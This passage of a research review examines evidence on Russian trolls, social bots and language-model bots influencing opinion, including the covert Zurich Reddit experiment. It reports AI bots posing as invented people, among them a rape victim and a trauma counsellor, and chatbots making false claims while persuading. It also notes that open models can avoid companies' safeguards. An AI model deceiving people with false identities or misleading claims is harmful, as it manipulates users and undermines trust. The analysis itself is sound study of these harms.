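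Among people who had contact with the trolls, trolls accounted for an average of 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets. The people most likely to engage with trolls were more interested in politics than other participants and already followed mostly political accounts from their own side. Bail and colleagues suggest that the trolls failed to polarise Americans because they mostly reached people who were already polarised.

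### What Twitter users received in 2016

Eady and colleagues had data from the election campaign itself. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 Twitter users three times between April and October 2016, then asked them after the election whether and how they had voted. The researchers also collected every post from the last eight months of the campaign by accounts these users followed, and searched the 1.2 billion posts for those from the agency.

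At least one post from the Russian campaign appeared in the timelines of 63% of the respondents, which would correspond to about 32 million American Twitter users. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen the agency's material over two years.

But a few respondents received most of the Russian posts. The top 1%, about 15 people, had 70% of them in their timelines, and the top 10% had 98%. Posts from the news media were spread much more evenly, with 24% going to the top 1%. The Russian posts also came mostly from a few accounts, with 1% of the Russian accounts producing 89% of the posts that respondents received.

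In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline contained about 4 Russian posts a day, 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians. Russian posts therefore made up under 3% of the total from these three groups. Most respondents received fewer Russian posts than the average, since the median respondent had none in any week of that month.

The Russian posts went mainly to strong Republicans, who were the least likely to need persuading. The campaign could also have tried to put left-wing Democrats off Clinton, so that they would stay at home or vote for a third party. But Eady and colleagues found that strong Democrats had not received unusually many Russian posts.

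The surveys asked for opinions on eight issues, including a wall on the Mexican border, tariffs on China and Trump's proposed ban on Muslims travelling to the US. Respondents also said where they thought Trump and Clinton stood on each issue, and the researchers used the distance between the two to measure perceived polarisation. Between April and October, people who received more Russian posts did not move significantly closer to Trump's positions, and they did not come to see the candidates as further apart.

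Eady and colleagues measured vote changes in three ways. The first compared each person's preference in April with their actual vote, and the second compared it with their preference in late October. The third also counted Clinton supporters who later abstained or chose a third party as a gain for Trump. All three estimates were close to zero and slightly favoured Clinton.

### How large an effect could the survey have missed?

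The survey could have missed a modest effect on opinions. Eady and colleagues could rule out relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations for all but one of 18 outcomes. That limit still allows for the Russian posts having an effect as large as the one in the earlier experiment with paid participants, where Republicans offered the chance to follow a liberal bot moved by about 0.11 standard deviations.

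The interval for the vote runs up to 0.78 percentage points in Trump's favour. Eady and colleagues compare this with his 0.77-point lead in Wisconsin. They write that the change was below 0.7 points in 95% of their simulations, which doesn't quite match the interval. They also call Wisconsin his narrowest win, although Michigan was closer, at 0.23 points. Wisconsin is still a sensible benchmark, because Clinton would have needed to win Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and Trump's lead was largest in Wisconsin.

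Comparing 0.78 directly with 0.77 is misleading for two reasons, which work in opposite directions. A voter who switches from Clinton to Trump takes a vote from one and gives it to the other, so the gap between them changes by two votes. But the estimate applies to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. If the tweets affected nobody else, the largest change in the national margin would be roughly

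0.78 × 2 × 0.21 ≈ 0.33 percentage points

An effect that big could have decided Michigan but not Wisconsin, so it would not have changed the winner. This rough calculation assumes that the effect was equally strong in every state and that Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else.

A more serious limit is that the survey measured these posts' effect only on the people who happened to receive them. A strong Republican who preferred Trump in April can't switch to him by November. The posts might have had more effect on undecided voters, and Eady and colleagues acknowledge that a different audience could have produced a different result. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that the agency's targeting was poor, or that its audience selected itself, than that its messages were harmless.

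Research on ordinary campaigning gives another reason to expect a small effect. Bail and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 49 field experiments that estimated the average effect of campaign contact on votes in general elections at zero. The parties in those experiments had local volunteers and knew the voters' names. Foreign trolls have neither advantage and often write in a second language, though they can pretend to be neighbours.

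### Russian holidays and betting odds

Almond and colleagues used Russia's public holidays as a natural experiment, comparing days instead of people. The 35% drop in tweets appeared on the holidays and not in the days before, which suggests it was not part of a longer decline. They then looked at how bettors rated the parties' chances on each holiday and on the ten days either side.

On PredictIt, a betting market open only to Americans, the Republicans' average chance of winning the presidency was about 52% between November 2014 and November 2016. On Russian holidays it was about one percentage point lower, and the Democrats' chance was about one point higher. The much smaller Iowa market showed a similar pattern. American holidays had no such effect. Russian holidays had no detectable effect on share prices or on how happy English-language tweets sounded, which makes a general change of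 mood a less likely explanation.

If a third less trolling lowers the Republicans' chances by one point, ending it might lower them by about three. Almond and colleagues mention this figure but do not present it as a proper estimate. The agency also worked on Facebook and Instagram, and Twitter may have missed some of its accounts, so nobody knows how much total trolling fell on a holiday.

The design is clever, but the betting results come from only 15 holidays. The analysis excludes 4 November 2016, the only Russian holiday in the autumn campaign, because the market closed too soon afterwards. That makes 12 June 2016 the last holiday included, almost five months before the election. Seven of the 15 fell before Trump announced his candidacy on 16 June 2015. Trolls could already have been attacking Clinton by then, but their absence on those seven days can't have hurt Trump's campaign because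 it had not begun.

With so few dates, other news could also have produced part of the pattern. For example, 8 March 2016 was both a Russian holiday and the day of the Michigan primaries. The holiday was International Women's Day, which Americans also notice and which might conceivably affect a female candidate's odds. The count of 15 also implies eight holidays a year, so New Year's Day seems to be among them, although the researchers had excluded it from their analysis of trolling because Americans celebrate it too.

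Russian hackers may take the same holidays as the trolls. In 2015 the security company FireEye noted that a hacking group it suspected of working for the Russian government appeared to stop work on Russian holidays. A change in the odds on those days might therefore be due to either group. An effect of hacking would still be Russian interference, but it would not be evidence about social media.

The main difficulty is that this evidence measures betting odds rather than votes. Republican odds were lower on the holidays than on the days around them, so they recovered afterwards. Voters whom trolls had won over would be unlikely to abandon Trump for a day and then return. The pattern makes more sense if some bettors were reading Twitter and reacting to what they saw that day. The trolls may therefore have influenced bettors without influencing voters.

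Almond and colleagues also looked at early betting on the 2020 election and found no effect of Russian holidays. This result is weak evidence against their theory because it covers only eight holidays, all about three years before the vote.

### Turning tweets into votes

Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2021), in *Social media, sentiment and public opinions*, studied bots regardless of who ran them. They collected tweets about the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US election from about a month before each vote to a month after. They kept those with keywords that clearly supported one side, which left 2.7 million tweets on Brexit and 7.2 million on the US election.

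An account counted as suspicious on any day when it posted a great deal, posted at least five times between midnight and six in the morning, or repeated the same text three times. New accounts that posted unusually often also counted as suspicious. Accounts that were suspicious on more than half of their days were classed as bots, though a human campaigner who often posted at night could also have met this rule. About 0.2% of accounts qualified, but they posted 12% of the Brexit tweets and 8% of the US ones.

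The researchers then measured how many tweets people posted in the minutes and hours after a bot's tweet. In the Brexit data, each tweet from a pro-Leave bot preceded about two extra tweets from human Leave supporters, compared with about 0.7 on the Remain side. People reacted much less to bots from the other side, and most of the response was over within a few hours.

Reading these patterns as influence assumes that bots did not respond to people within the same ten minutes. People and bots might also have reacted to the same event. This is less likely because the results barely changed when Gorodnichenko and colleagues accounted for the number of news stories published at the time. But their news data would miss a remark in a live television debate, for example, until a journalist had written about it.

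They also looked for active users who changed sides, posting for one campaign, retweeting a bot from the other, and then posting in support of the bot's campaign. About 10% of active users in the Brexit data and 6% in the US data did this at least once. They did not report how many changed sides after retweeting a human. They also judged support by keywords, so a sarcastic hashtag could be counted as a change of sides.

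The researchers used their model to estimate how many tweets people would have posted without bots. They then measured how one side's share of tweets was related to its share of the vote across UK regions and American states. They multiplied the two results to get a possible effect of bots on the vote.

| Step | Leave | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Share of human tweets on the day before the vote | 62.76% | 48.09% |
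| Estimated share without bots | 60.69% | 54.13% |
| Difference made by bots | +2.07 points | −6.04 points |
| Change in vote share that goes with one extra point of tweet share | 0.54 points | 0.60 points |
| Implied effect of bots on vote share | +1.12 points | −3.62 points |

The bots lowered Trump's share of the vote in this calculation because pro-Clinton tweets surged in the last few days. Press coverage gave the opposite impression. The National, reporting on an earlier version with slightly different figures, wrote that bots might explain 3.23 percentage points of the vote for Trump.

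The weakest step is relating tweets to votes. The British figure comes from 12 regions, and its standard error is about as large as the figure itself, so there may be no relationship. The American figure is more precise, but it doesn't show that extra tweets cause extra votes. In the rent-cap example, a neighbourhood full of landlords will both tweet more and vote more against the cap. A bot that provokes those landlords into tweeting twice as often doesn't give them any more votes.

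Gorodnichenko and colleagues say that the relationship is not causal, but they still use it for a prediction and suggest that bots could have influenced the outcome because both votes were so close. Their own estimate does not support this for Brexit. Leave won 51.9% of the vote, and subtracting 1.12 points still leaves it with 50.8%. The American estimate is hard to believe because it implies that, without bots, Trump's share of the votes cast for the two main candidates would have been more than 52% instead of about 49%, and he would have won the popular vote comfortably.

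The study is therefore reasonable evidence that bots and people on the same side tweeted in quick succession, but not useful evidence about votes.

### Do the results contradict each other?

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Eady and colleagues asked people how they had voted, Almond and colleagues used bettors' expectations, and Gorodnichenko and colleagues counted tweets. A campaign could easily make its supporters tweet more, or briefly move a betting market, without changing any votes.

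The betting result and the survey are also closer than they seem, because in a close race a tiny change in expected votes can noticeably change a candidate's chances. Suppose bettors expected a near tie but thought the final margin could easily be six points either way (one standard deviation). A three-point fall in the Republicans' chance of winning would then correspond to a change of about 0.45 percentage points in the expected margin. The upper end of the survey's interval works out at about 0.33 points, but that covers only Twitter, while the holidays also reduced activity on other platforms. Both results could be right if the agency's whole campaign shifted the margin toward Trump by a few tenths of a point.

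Neither the survey nor the betting odds establish that Russian tweets had any effect on voters. The survey results are as compatible with no effect as with some effect, and the betting odds may have moved for reasons unrelated to voters. Where the two differ, the survey deserves more weight because it followed the same individuals and recorded their votes. Its uncertainty interval makes it unlikely that Russian tweets swayed millions of voters, but the margins in 2016 were small enough that it can't rule out a politically important effect in a single state.

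### Effects outside the data

These studies left out much of the Russian operation. Neither survey covered Facebook or Instagram, where the agency was also active and where some users may have been easier to persuade. They also did not cover the emails that Russian hackers stole from Clinton's campaign and WikiLeaks published in the final weeks before the election. Those emails received a lot of news coverage, and their effect could have been much larger or smaller than the trolls'.

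Some of the agency's material also left the platform or reached a wider public through famous people. Almond and colleagues mention that Eric Trump, Donald Trump Jr. and Trump's campaign manager, Kellyanne Conway, posted material from @TEN_GOP, a suspected Russian troll account. If a journalist then reports a claim from that material on television, people with no Russian posts in their timelines hear it too. A survey that compares Twitter users who had many Russian posts in their timelines with users who had few would miss this effect, because both groups watch the same news.

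The study by Eady and colleagues could also have missed effects on small groups. The agency tried to discourage Black Americans from voting. The study's broadest measure included people who abstained, but its national sample of 1,496 had too few Black respondents to detect a small drop in their turnout, which could matter in a close state.

The campaign may also have harmed trust in elections, even if it changed no votes. Eady and colleagues suggest that its largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked. Many people doubted that Trump had won legitimately, largely because they believed Russian interference had decided the result. The researchers think this distrust may have made Americans more willing to accept claims of fraud in 2020.

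## Can bots shift opinion without persuading anyone directly?

The surveys of the 2016 election could not detect influence that reached people whether or not they had encountered Russian accounts. Bots could produce such influence, for example, by making an opinion look more popular than it is, discouraging people who disagree from speaking up, or feeding misleading signals to the algorithms that choose what everyone sees.

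*A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a research review, concludes that bots can be "remarkably influential at the collective level" even when they barely influence individuals. The best-known support for this idea comes from simulations, in which programmed users follow fixed rules. Experiments on people have tested some of those rules, with mixed results.

### Silencing the other side

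In Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory of the spiral of silence, people fear social isolation, so they notice which opinions others express and keep quiet if they seem to be outnumbered. Their silence makes their side look even smaller, so more people on that side stop speaking. An opinion that only a minority holds may end up dominating the discussion.

In 2019 Björn Ross and colleagues at the University of Duisburg-Essen simulated this process with 1,000 users and added bots. Each simulated user is for or against something and never changes sides. Users differ in how easily they censor themselves, and each has a level of confidence. In every round, a user looks at the contacts who are speaking, subtracts the number who disagree from the number who agree, and divides by the total. A positive result raises the user's confidence and a negative one lowers it. Users whose confidence falls too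 low stop speaking. Cabrera, Ross and colleagues later reused these rules in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression* (2021).

Suppose a resident in the rent-cap example supports the cap and has seven contacts who post about it, four for and three against. The result is (4 − 3) / 7, or about +0.14, so the resident becomes more confident. If two of the landlords' bots join the resident's contacts, the result is (4 − 5) / 9, or about −0.11. The resident then loses confidence each round and eventually stops posting. Friends who support the cap see one fewer supporter, and some may stop posting too.

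In simulation runs without bots, each side came to dominate half the time. Bots that made up 2% to 4% of the network raised their side's chance to 66%, according to The Star's *How social bots tip the scales in public debate on social media* (2019). The study describes this as tipping the balance "in two out of three cases", which overstates the bots' effect because their side would have won half of all runs anyway. On balance, they changed the result in about one run in six. The outcome also depended on how densely the users were connected and how central the bots were, so there was no fixed share of bots at which the majority tipped.

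The result soon circulated as a fact about real discussions. In an article from Freie Universität Berlin, the media researcher Ulrike Klinger said that recent studies "have shown" that 2% to 4% of participants is enough to change the climate of a discussion. Tagesspiegel Background's *The Social Bot Fairy Tale* called the simulation "methodologically bizarre". That seems too harsh, but the result depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions.

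The most important assumption is that opinion starts out evenly divided, which makes the balance easy to tip. Cabrera and colleagues varied the split in a version without bots and found that it mattered more than any other setting they tested. When fewer than about 30% of users held an opinion, it almost disappeared from the discussion. A few dozen bots would presumably struggle to reverse a majority that large.

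Ross and colleagues' network also had no separate communities. Cabrera and colleagues found that a minority opinion survives better in a network of many small communities with few links between them, and real networks often have this structure. The simulated users learned what others thought only from their contacts' posts, whereas real residents also read newspapers and talk to their neighbours.

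Even if the spiral works as described, it changes what people say without changing their beliefs. A resident who has stopped posting can still vote for the cap in a secret ballot. The bots would have distorted the debate, but they would affect the referendum only if the apparent consensus later changed people's minds or kept them from voting.

### Influence through the recommender system

A recommender system is the algorithm that picks posts for each user's feed, usually by predicting what the user will respond to. It learns from past behaviour on the platform, including that of bots. A bot could therefore affect what people see even if they have never followed it.

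Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian (2022), in *Indirect causal influence of a single bot on opinion dynamics*, tested indirect influence with 100 simulated users and one bot that nobody followed. They drew the users' opinions at random around 0.4 and fixed the bot's at 0.8. The feeds were random for the first ten rounds. After that, the recommender used each user's past responses to predict which posts would get a reaction.

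The researchers assumed that surprising or sensational content attracts attention, so the simulated users were more likely to respond to a post the further it was from their own opinion. Responding in agreement made a user's opinion more extreme, while responding in disagreement made it less certain. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times with the bot and 100 times without it, using the same random numbers in both conditions.

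The bot shifted the average opinion by 5%. In a typical round, only two or three users changed their opinion after responding to one of its posts. But nearly all users' final opinions differed by 33 to 48 percentage points from the ones they had in the run without the bot.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If everyone had moved at least 33 points in the same direction, the average would have moved at least that far too. Some users may have moved in opposite directions, or the researchers may have measured the two changes differently. Simulations of this kind can also be sensitive to any small disturbance, so adding one more ordinary user might have shifted individual opinions just as much. Pescetelli and colleagues compared simulations with the bot to simulations with no extra account, so they can't rule this out.

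The influence was also more direct than it sounds. Nobody followed the bot, but the recommender put its posts into people's feeds, and reading them changed people's opinions. Isolating the bot's effect on the algorithm would have required training the recommender on the bot's behaviour while hiding its posts. A single bot is also a large presence among 100 users. The same share of a platform with 100 million users would be about a million bots.

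How much this matters on real platforms depends on how far algorithms determine what people see. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed behavioural research in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* and called it a common misperception that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to problematic content. If they are right, bots that work through recommendation algorithms will mostly reach people who were already looking for such material.

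A person who picks up an opinion from a bot may pass it on to friends, so bots can also influence people they never contact. *The strength of weak bots* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2021) describes a simulation in which bots with less direct influence could spread their views further. A very influential bot made its contacts so unlike their friends that the friends were no longer influenced by them, while a weaker bot's contacts stayed similar enough to keep influencing others. This result assumes that people are mainly influenced by those who resemble them.

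### Crowding out better content

People have time for only so many posts, so each bot post they see takes the place of another. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) models this limit. Every post in the model has a quality, such as how true it is, and an appeal, which determines how likely people are to share it. The two are equal for human posts, but bot posts have no quality and are at least as appealing as human ones.

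The average quality of the posts in circulation dropped abruptly once people followed 1% or more of the bots. This is a share of the bots, not of all accounts, so if an operator ran 1,000 bots, each person would have to follow about ten. Above 1%, quality was already so low that making the bots' posts more appealing made little difference.

Bots that targeted popular users did little more damage than bots that targeted users at random. When the bots had few followers, targeting popular users was slightly more harmful, but the difference nearly disappeared when people posted a lot of new material. When the bots had more followers, targeting popular users was less harmful, because the bad posts piled up in feeds that were already full of them and many ordinary users saw fewer. An operator who wants to spoil a whole debate might therefore do better to connect with as many ordinary users as possible.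 Truong, Lou and colleagues later simulated several such tactics on a real network in *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics*.

Lou and colleagues checked their model against data from Facebook and Twitter. The model reproduced the finding that unreliable articles can spread as widely as reliable ones, but only when it included bots. With bots, it also reproduced the pattern that Shao and colleagues had found on Twitter, where human sharing of unreliable articles rose faster than bot sharing.

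That last result follows from the assumption that only bots post appealing rubbish. People also invent and share rumours, and Vosoughi and colleagues concluded that people were the reason false stories spread further than true ones. The model shows that bots alone could produce the pattern, but other causes could too. It also doesn't represent opinions, so it can't show whether people believed what they shared.

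### An estimate for the 2016 campaign

Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks*, applied a model of opinion change to real Twitter accounts. An opinion is a number between 0 and 1. When someone posts, each follower's opinion moves a little towards the opinion in the post:

new opinion = (1 − w) × θ + w × X

Here θ is the follower's old opinion, X is the opinion in the post, and w is the weight the follower gives the post. Suppose a resident's support for the rent cap is 0.60 and w is 0.1. After one bot post that completely opposes the cap (X = 0), support falls to 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54. If w stays the same, a second such post lowers it to about 0.49.

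In the full model, w shrinks over time, and each person's opinion eventually settles at the average of the opinions of the accounts they follow, weighted by how often those accounts post. The table shows the result for a resident who follows two neighbours and one bot. The neighbours' opinions stay at 0.7 and 0.5, each posts twice a day, and the bot's opinion is always 0.

| Bot's posts per day | Resident's final support for the cap |
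|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.10 |

The bot can therefore win the resident over by posting more, without a better argument. A real resident would probably start to ignore or unfollow an account that posted the same message 20 times a day. Under complex contagion, extra posts from one account would add nothing.

The researchers applied the model to 77,563 users who had tweeted about the second debate between Trump and Clinton. Their detection algorithm classified 396 of them (0.5%) as bots. A text classifier rated each user's opinion from 0 (against Trump) to 1 (for Trump) based on their tweets. The researchers treated the bots and everyone with an extreme opinion as "stubborn", meaning they influenced others but never changed their own opinions.

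In the model, the bots lowered other users' average opinion of Trump from 0.58 to 0.43, even though 260 bots strongly supported him and only 136 strongly opposed him. The anti-Trump bots posted more, with a median of 475 tweets compared with 318 for the pro-Trump bots.

When the researchers gave every account the same posting rate, the bots' estimated effect reversed. The average was 0.23 without bots and 0.25 with them, a slight shift towards Trump. This change alone also moved the average without bots from 0.58 to 0.23, more than twice the effect they had attributed to the bots. So the estimate depends mainly on how much influence a frequent poster's extra tweets have, which the study did not measure.

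The number of bots was a poor guide to their estimated effect. In a later debate about Brexit, bots made up 5.6% of the accounts but hardly moved average opinion. In a discussion of the yellow vest protests, they made up 12% and caused a large shift in favour of the protesters.

Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues found that the model's predictions correlated with the opinions people expressed in their tweets, at 0.43 for the US debate and 0.78 for the other two discussions. This support is weaker than it appears because people choose whom to follow. A Trump supporter who follows other Trump supporters will match the model's prediction even if none of them influenced the others.

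In the model, users who are not stubborn also have no lasting convictions. Their final opinions depend entirely on the stubborn accounts, whatever they believed at first. Under that assumption, small groups of bots are bound to look powerful as long as they post often and people follow them. The 2016 figures are best read as estimates of what would have happened if people behaved this way.

### Tests of fake popularity on people

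Experiments show that people respond to fake signs of popularity. Cabrera and colleagues cite an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, published in 2013, as evidence that people adapt their ratings to the crowd's. Muchnik's team gave randomly chosen comments on a discussion site one fake vote, up or down. A fake upvote made readers 32% more likely to add an upvote and raised the comment's final score by 25% on average. Readers tended to correct fake downvotes.

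This is an unusually clean test because only the false signal varied between otherwise similar comments. A bot could easily cast such a vote. But upvoting takes almost no effort, and the experiment did not measure whether readers came to believe the comments.

Fake comments can influence people's opinions and their impression of what others think. In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2020) showed 2,353 people pro-Russian comments of the kind used in astroturfing. The comments changed some participants' opinions and made them less certain, even when the researchers had warned them beforehand. But participants may have found the arguments convincing, so the study does not show that the appearance of public support caused these effects.

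A second experiment by Zerback and Töpfl came closer to testing the indirect route, because it measured what readers thought the public believed. A few comments were enough to bias that impression, according to the University of Passau's *New article published: The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments*. The researchers also tested three kinds of advance warning. Only the one that rebutted the specific arguments in the comments helped, and its effect soon wore off. A platform would therefore have to know a campaign's arguments in advance and repeat its warning regularly.

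Language-model bots can also make people worse at judging news. Lu, Lim and Yin (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences*, had 176 Americans judge whether political news stories were real or fake. One group saw three comments by humans below each story. A second group also saw three comments by bots built on GPT-4o, and a third saw three bot replies to the human comments. The bots always defended fake stories and cast doubt on real ones.

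Both kinds of bots made participants less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. By a rough calculation, that is 12 percentage points, or one more mistake in every eight or nine stories. Participants had a reason to try, since they could earn five cents for each correct answer. But the researchers had picked stories that people found hard to judge, and bots would probably sway readers less on stories they knew more about.

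The bots also made people less willing to share real news, and the separate comments had a larger effect than the replies. An operator could therefore use such bots to discredit accurate reporting. However, the bots did not make people more willing to share fake news in this experiment.

The effect appeared mainly among people whose politics conflicted with the story. Lu and colleagues suggest that these people found the bots convincing because they already preferred to believe what the bots were saying. For example, a Democrat who reads a true story that favours Republicans may welcome three comments calling it fake.

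The experiment can't show how much of this was due to social pressure, because the bots added arguments as well as apparent people. The groups with bots saw twice as many contributions as the control group. A stricter test would attribute the same three arguments to one commenter in one group and to three commenters in another.

### Fake trends

Many platforms list the topics attracting the most posts. An operator whose bots post one hashtag often enough may get it onto that list, where people who follow none of the bots will see it. The topic then appears to be something the public cares about.

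bidt's *the effect of social bots on political discussions in social networks*, an overview from a Bavarian research institute, describes artificial trends as one way bots create an impression of broad support. It also argues that such distortions matter less on social media itself than when they reach the mass media, because social media is not where people mainly form their political opinions. A fake trend may thus be most useful to an operator when a journalist reports it as real.

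Fake trends should work only if appearing on the trending list draws in people who would not otherwise have joined. Mønsted and colleagues showed that bots can start new hashtags and get real users to retweet them, but those users saw the hashtags through bots they followed. To measure the list's effect, researchers could use a natural experiment, comparing topics that just made the list with topics that just missed it. This would measure attention rather than opinion, and people often join a trending topic to object to it.

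### Do people behave like the simulated users?

The best-supported assumption is that people misjudge public opinion when others distort what they see. Zerback and Töpfl found this in their second experiment with only a few comments. But Cabrera and colleagues cite other research in which what people saw online only slightly affected their estimates of public opinion. The effect may be larger for unfamiliar topics, where people have little other information.

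There is less support for the idea that feeling outnumbered silences people. In the study of Extinction Rebellion, people tweeted more after meeting "astroturf" accounts, though not after meeting other bots. The study could not establish cause, but it suggests that opposition can provoke people as well as intimidate them. In a spiral-of-silence model, by contrast, meeting more opposition can only lower people's confidence.

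In Bail and colleagues' field experiment, the liberal bot pushed Republicans slightly away from the views it posted. This is a problem for models in which every post pulls readers towards the view it expresses. A model that allowed for such reactions might predict that some bots help the side they oppose.

Influence that spreads from one person to the next is harder to test because the researcher has to observe a whole network. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* offers some evidence, since the bot in that experiment changed which other people participants chose to follow. Participants' reports were a poor guide to whether a bot was present, as 51% of those in networks with a bot said they had interacted with one, but so did 22% of those in networks without one. The bot was accurate, and a deceptive bot might not do as well.

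Human data therefore support some of these models' first steps better than the large collective effects they predict. A fake crowd can shift ratings, bias impressions of public opinion and make people doubt true stories. Whether such changes spread through a network or fade depends on how people react to one another, and the models mostly rely on assumptions about those reactions. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning whole discussion groups, with their members' consent, to include bots or not. If members who never saw a bot's post also changed their opinions, that would be good evidence of indirect influence.

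## Are language-model bots better at changing minds?

Most bots in the older experiments reposted other people's words or sent everyone nearly the same message. A language-model bot can read what someone has written and argue with them for as long as they keep answering. In controlled trials, such conversations shift opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, and by 2026 language models were outperforming expert human persuaders. But in a 2026 test of covert persuasion in everyday use, the effect was only about a tenth as large as that of one open conversation.

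### The experiment on r/changemyview

The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit is the closest test so far of covert language-model bots. It took place on r/changemyview, a forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who reconsiders because of a comment awards its author a "delta" (Δ). Between November 2024 and March 2025, 34 fake accounts posted more than 1,500 comments there.

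According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' short anonymous draft, the system skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the language models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received another model's guesses at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For every post, the system wrote 16 replies and a language model picked the best one in a knockout tournament. The accounts usually posted it after about 15 minutes, and a researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content.

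| Author of the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with personal information | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI with the post only | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on past winners | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The draft concludes that the bots were three to six times as persuasive as people. That ratio is unreliable because the researchers randomised only which of the three kinds of bot replied. The human figure comes from ordinary direct replies, including careless ones, while each bot comment was the best of 16 attempts. The bots also replied early, though the researchers report that adjusting for timing did not change the result. In a fairer comparison, the personalised bots had a higher success rate than about 98% of active users who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

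The researchers also commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that later disappeared, which left 478. If posters who kept their opinion were more likely to delete their posts, this made the bots look more successful than they were. According to The Decoder, the accounts received 137 deltas in total, or about one for every 11 comments. That is half the rate of the best condition, although some posts probably disappeared before the posters could award a delta.

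In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments. The bots claimed an identity, such as a profession or a nationality, in 43% of them and referred to the identity of the poster or another group in 46%. About 65% appealed to personal experience, which the bots did not have, and 75% cited outside sources. The moderators' list of personas, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), includes a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

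Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the bots claimed authority much more often than human commenters do and were more adversarial, but their figures for humans come from earlier studies of other discussions. The finding that the bots were more adversarial may also mean little, because 93% of their comments contained disagreement and the forum requires every direct reply to challenge the post. More importantly, the public archive doesn't show which condition each comment belonged to, so nobody outside the team can tell whether the bots won any deltas with invented identities that they would not have won with honest arguments.

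A delta is also an ambiguous measure. In a discussion about teachers' pay that the draft reproduces, the poster awards one to thank a commenter for raising factors the poster had ignored. Nobody followed up with the posters, so a delta could reflect a lasting change of belief or a concession the poster soon forgot. Deltas can also understate persuasion. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of older discussions on the forum, points out that only the original poster's award counts and that the measure almost certainly misses smaller shifts.

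The participants had asked for counterarguments, which the researchers gave as one reason the experiment was ethical. This is also the main reason not to apply the success rates elsewhere, since few people post on social media hoping to have their minds changed. The university told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*), so the draft will probably remain the only account of the results.

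The experiment is still good evidence that bots could take part in a demanding debate for four months without arousing suspicion. According to the draft, no user suggested that an AI had written the comments. The bots also persuaded some posters to award a delta. It is unclear how much better they were than people at this, or whether anyone's belief changed for long.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

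Controlled trials measure opinions directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

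The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what made models more persuasive.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
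| Picking each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

The first row matters for social media, where most people see a post and never start a conversation. The 200-word messages still moved opinions by about seven points, but the researchers paid participants to take part.

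For the third row, the researchers used about 56,000 earlier conversations to train a model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. With this method, a small open model that can run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A bot operator could therefore avoid the leading companies' models and their safeguards.

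Facts worked better than psychological techniques. Chatbots that appealed to people's moral values, or encouraged them to reflect on their own experiences, were less persuasive than those with no particular strategy. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in experiments on three national elections and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to Science in Poland. That is about four times the effect of traditional political advertising in the two previous elections. In Canada, where more than 1,500 voters took part, the effect was nearly three times as large as in the United States.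 It fell by more than half when the researchers barred the chatbot from using facts and data.

### The cost in accuracy

The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check more than 466,000 claims, and it rated 81% accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points. About 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

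The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. In one condition, the researchers told a model to make up information, and its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that has to produce dozens of factual claims in a few minutes probably runs out of accurate ones and starts making errors.

A bot can plant false beliefs even if its operator never told it to lie, and an operator who wants to lie may gain nothing by lying. People are also poor at noticing false claims. In a later set of trials, listeners were about as likely to think a speaker had made things up whether few or many of the speaker's claims were false.

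### Comparison with human persuaders

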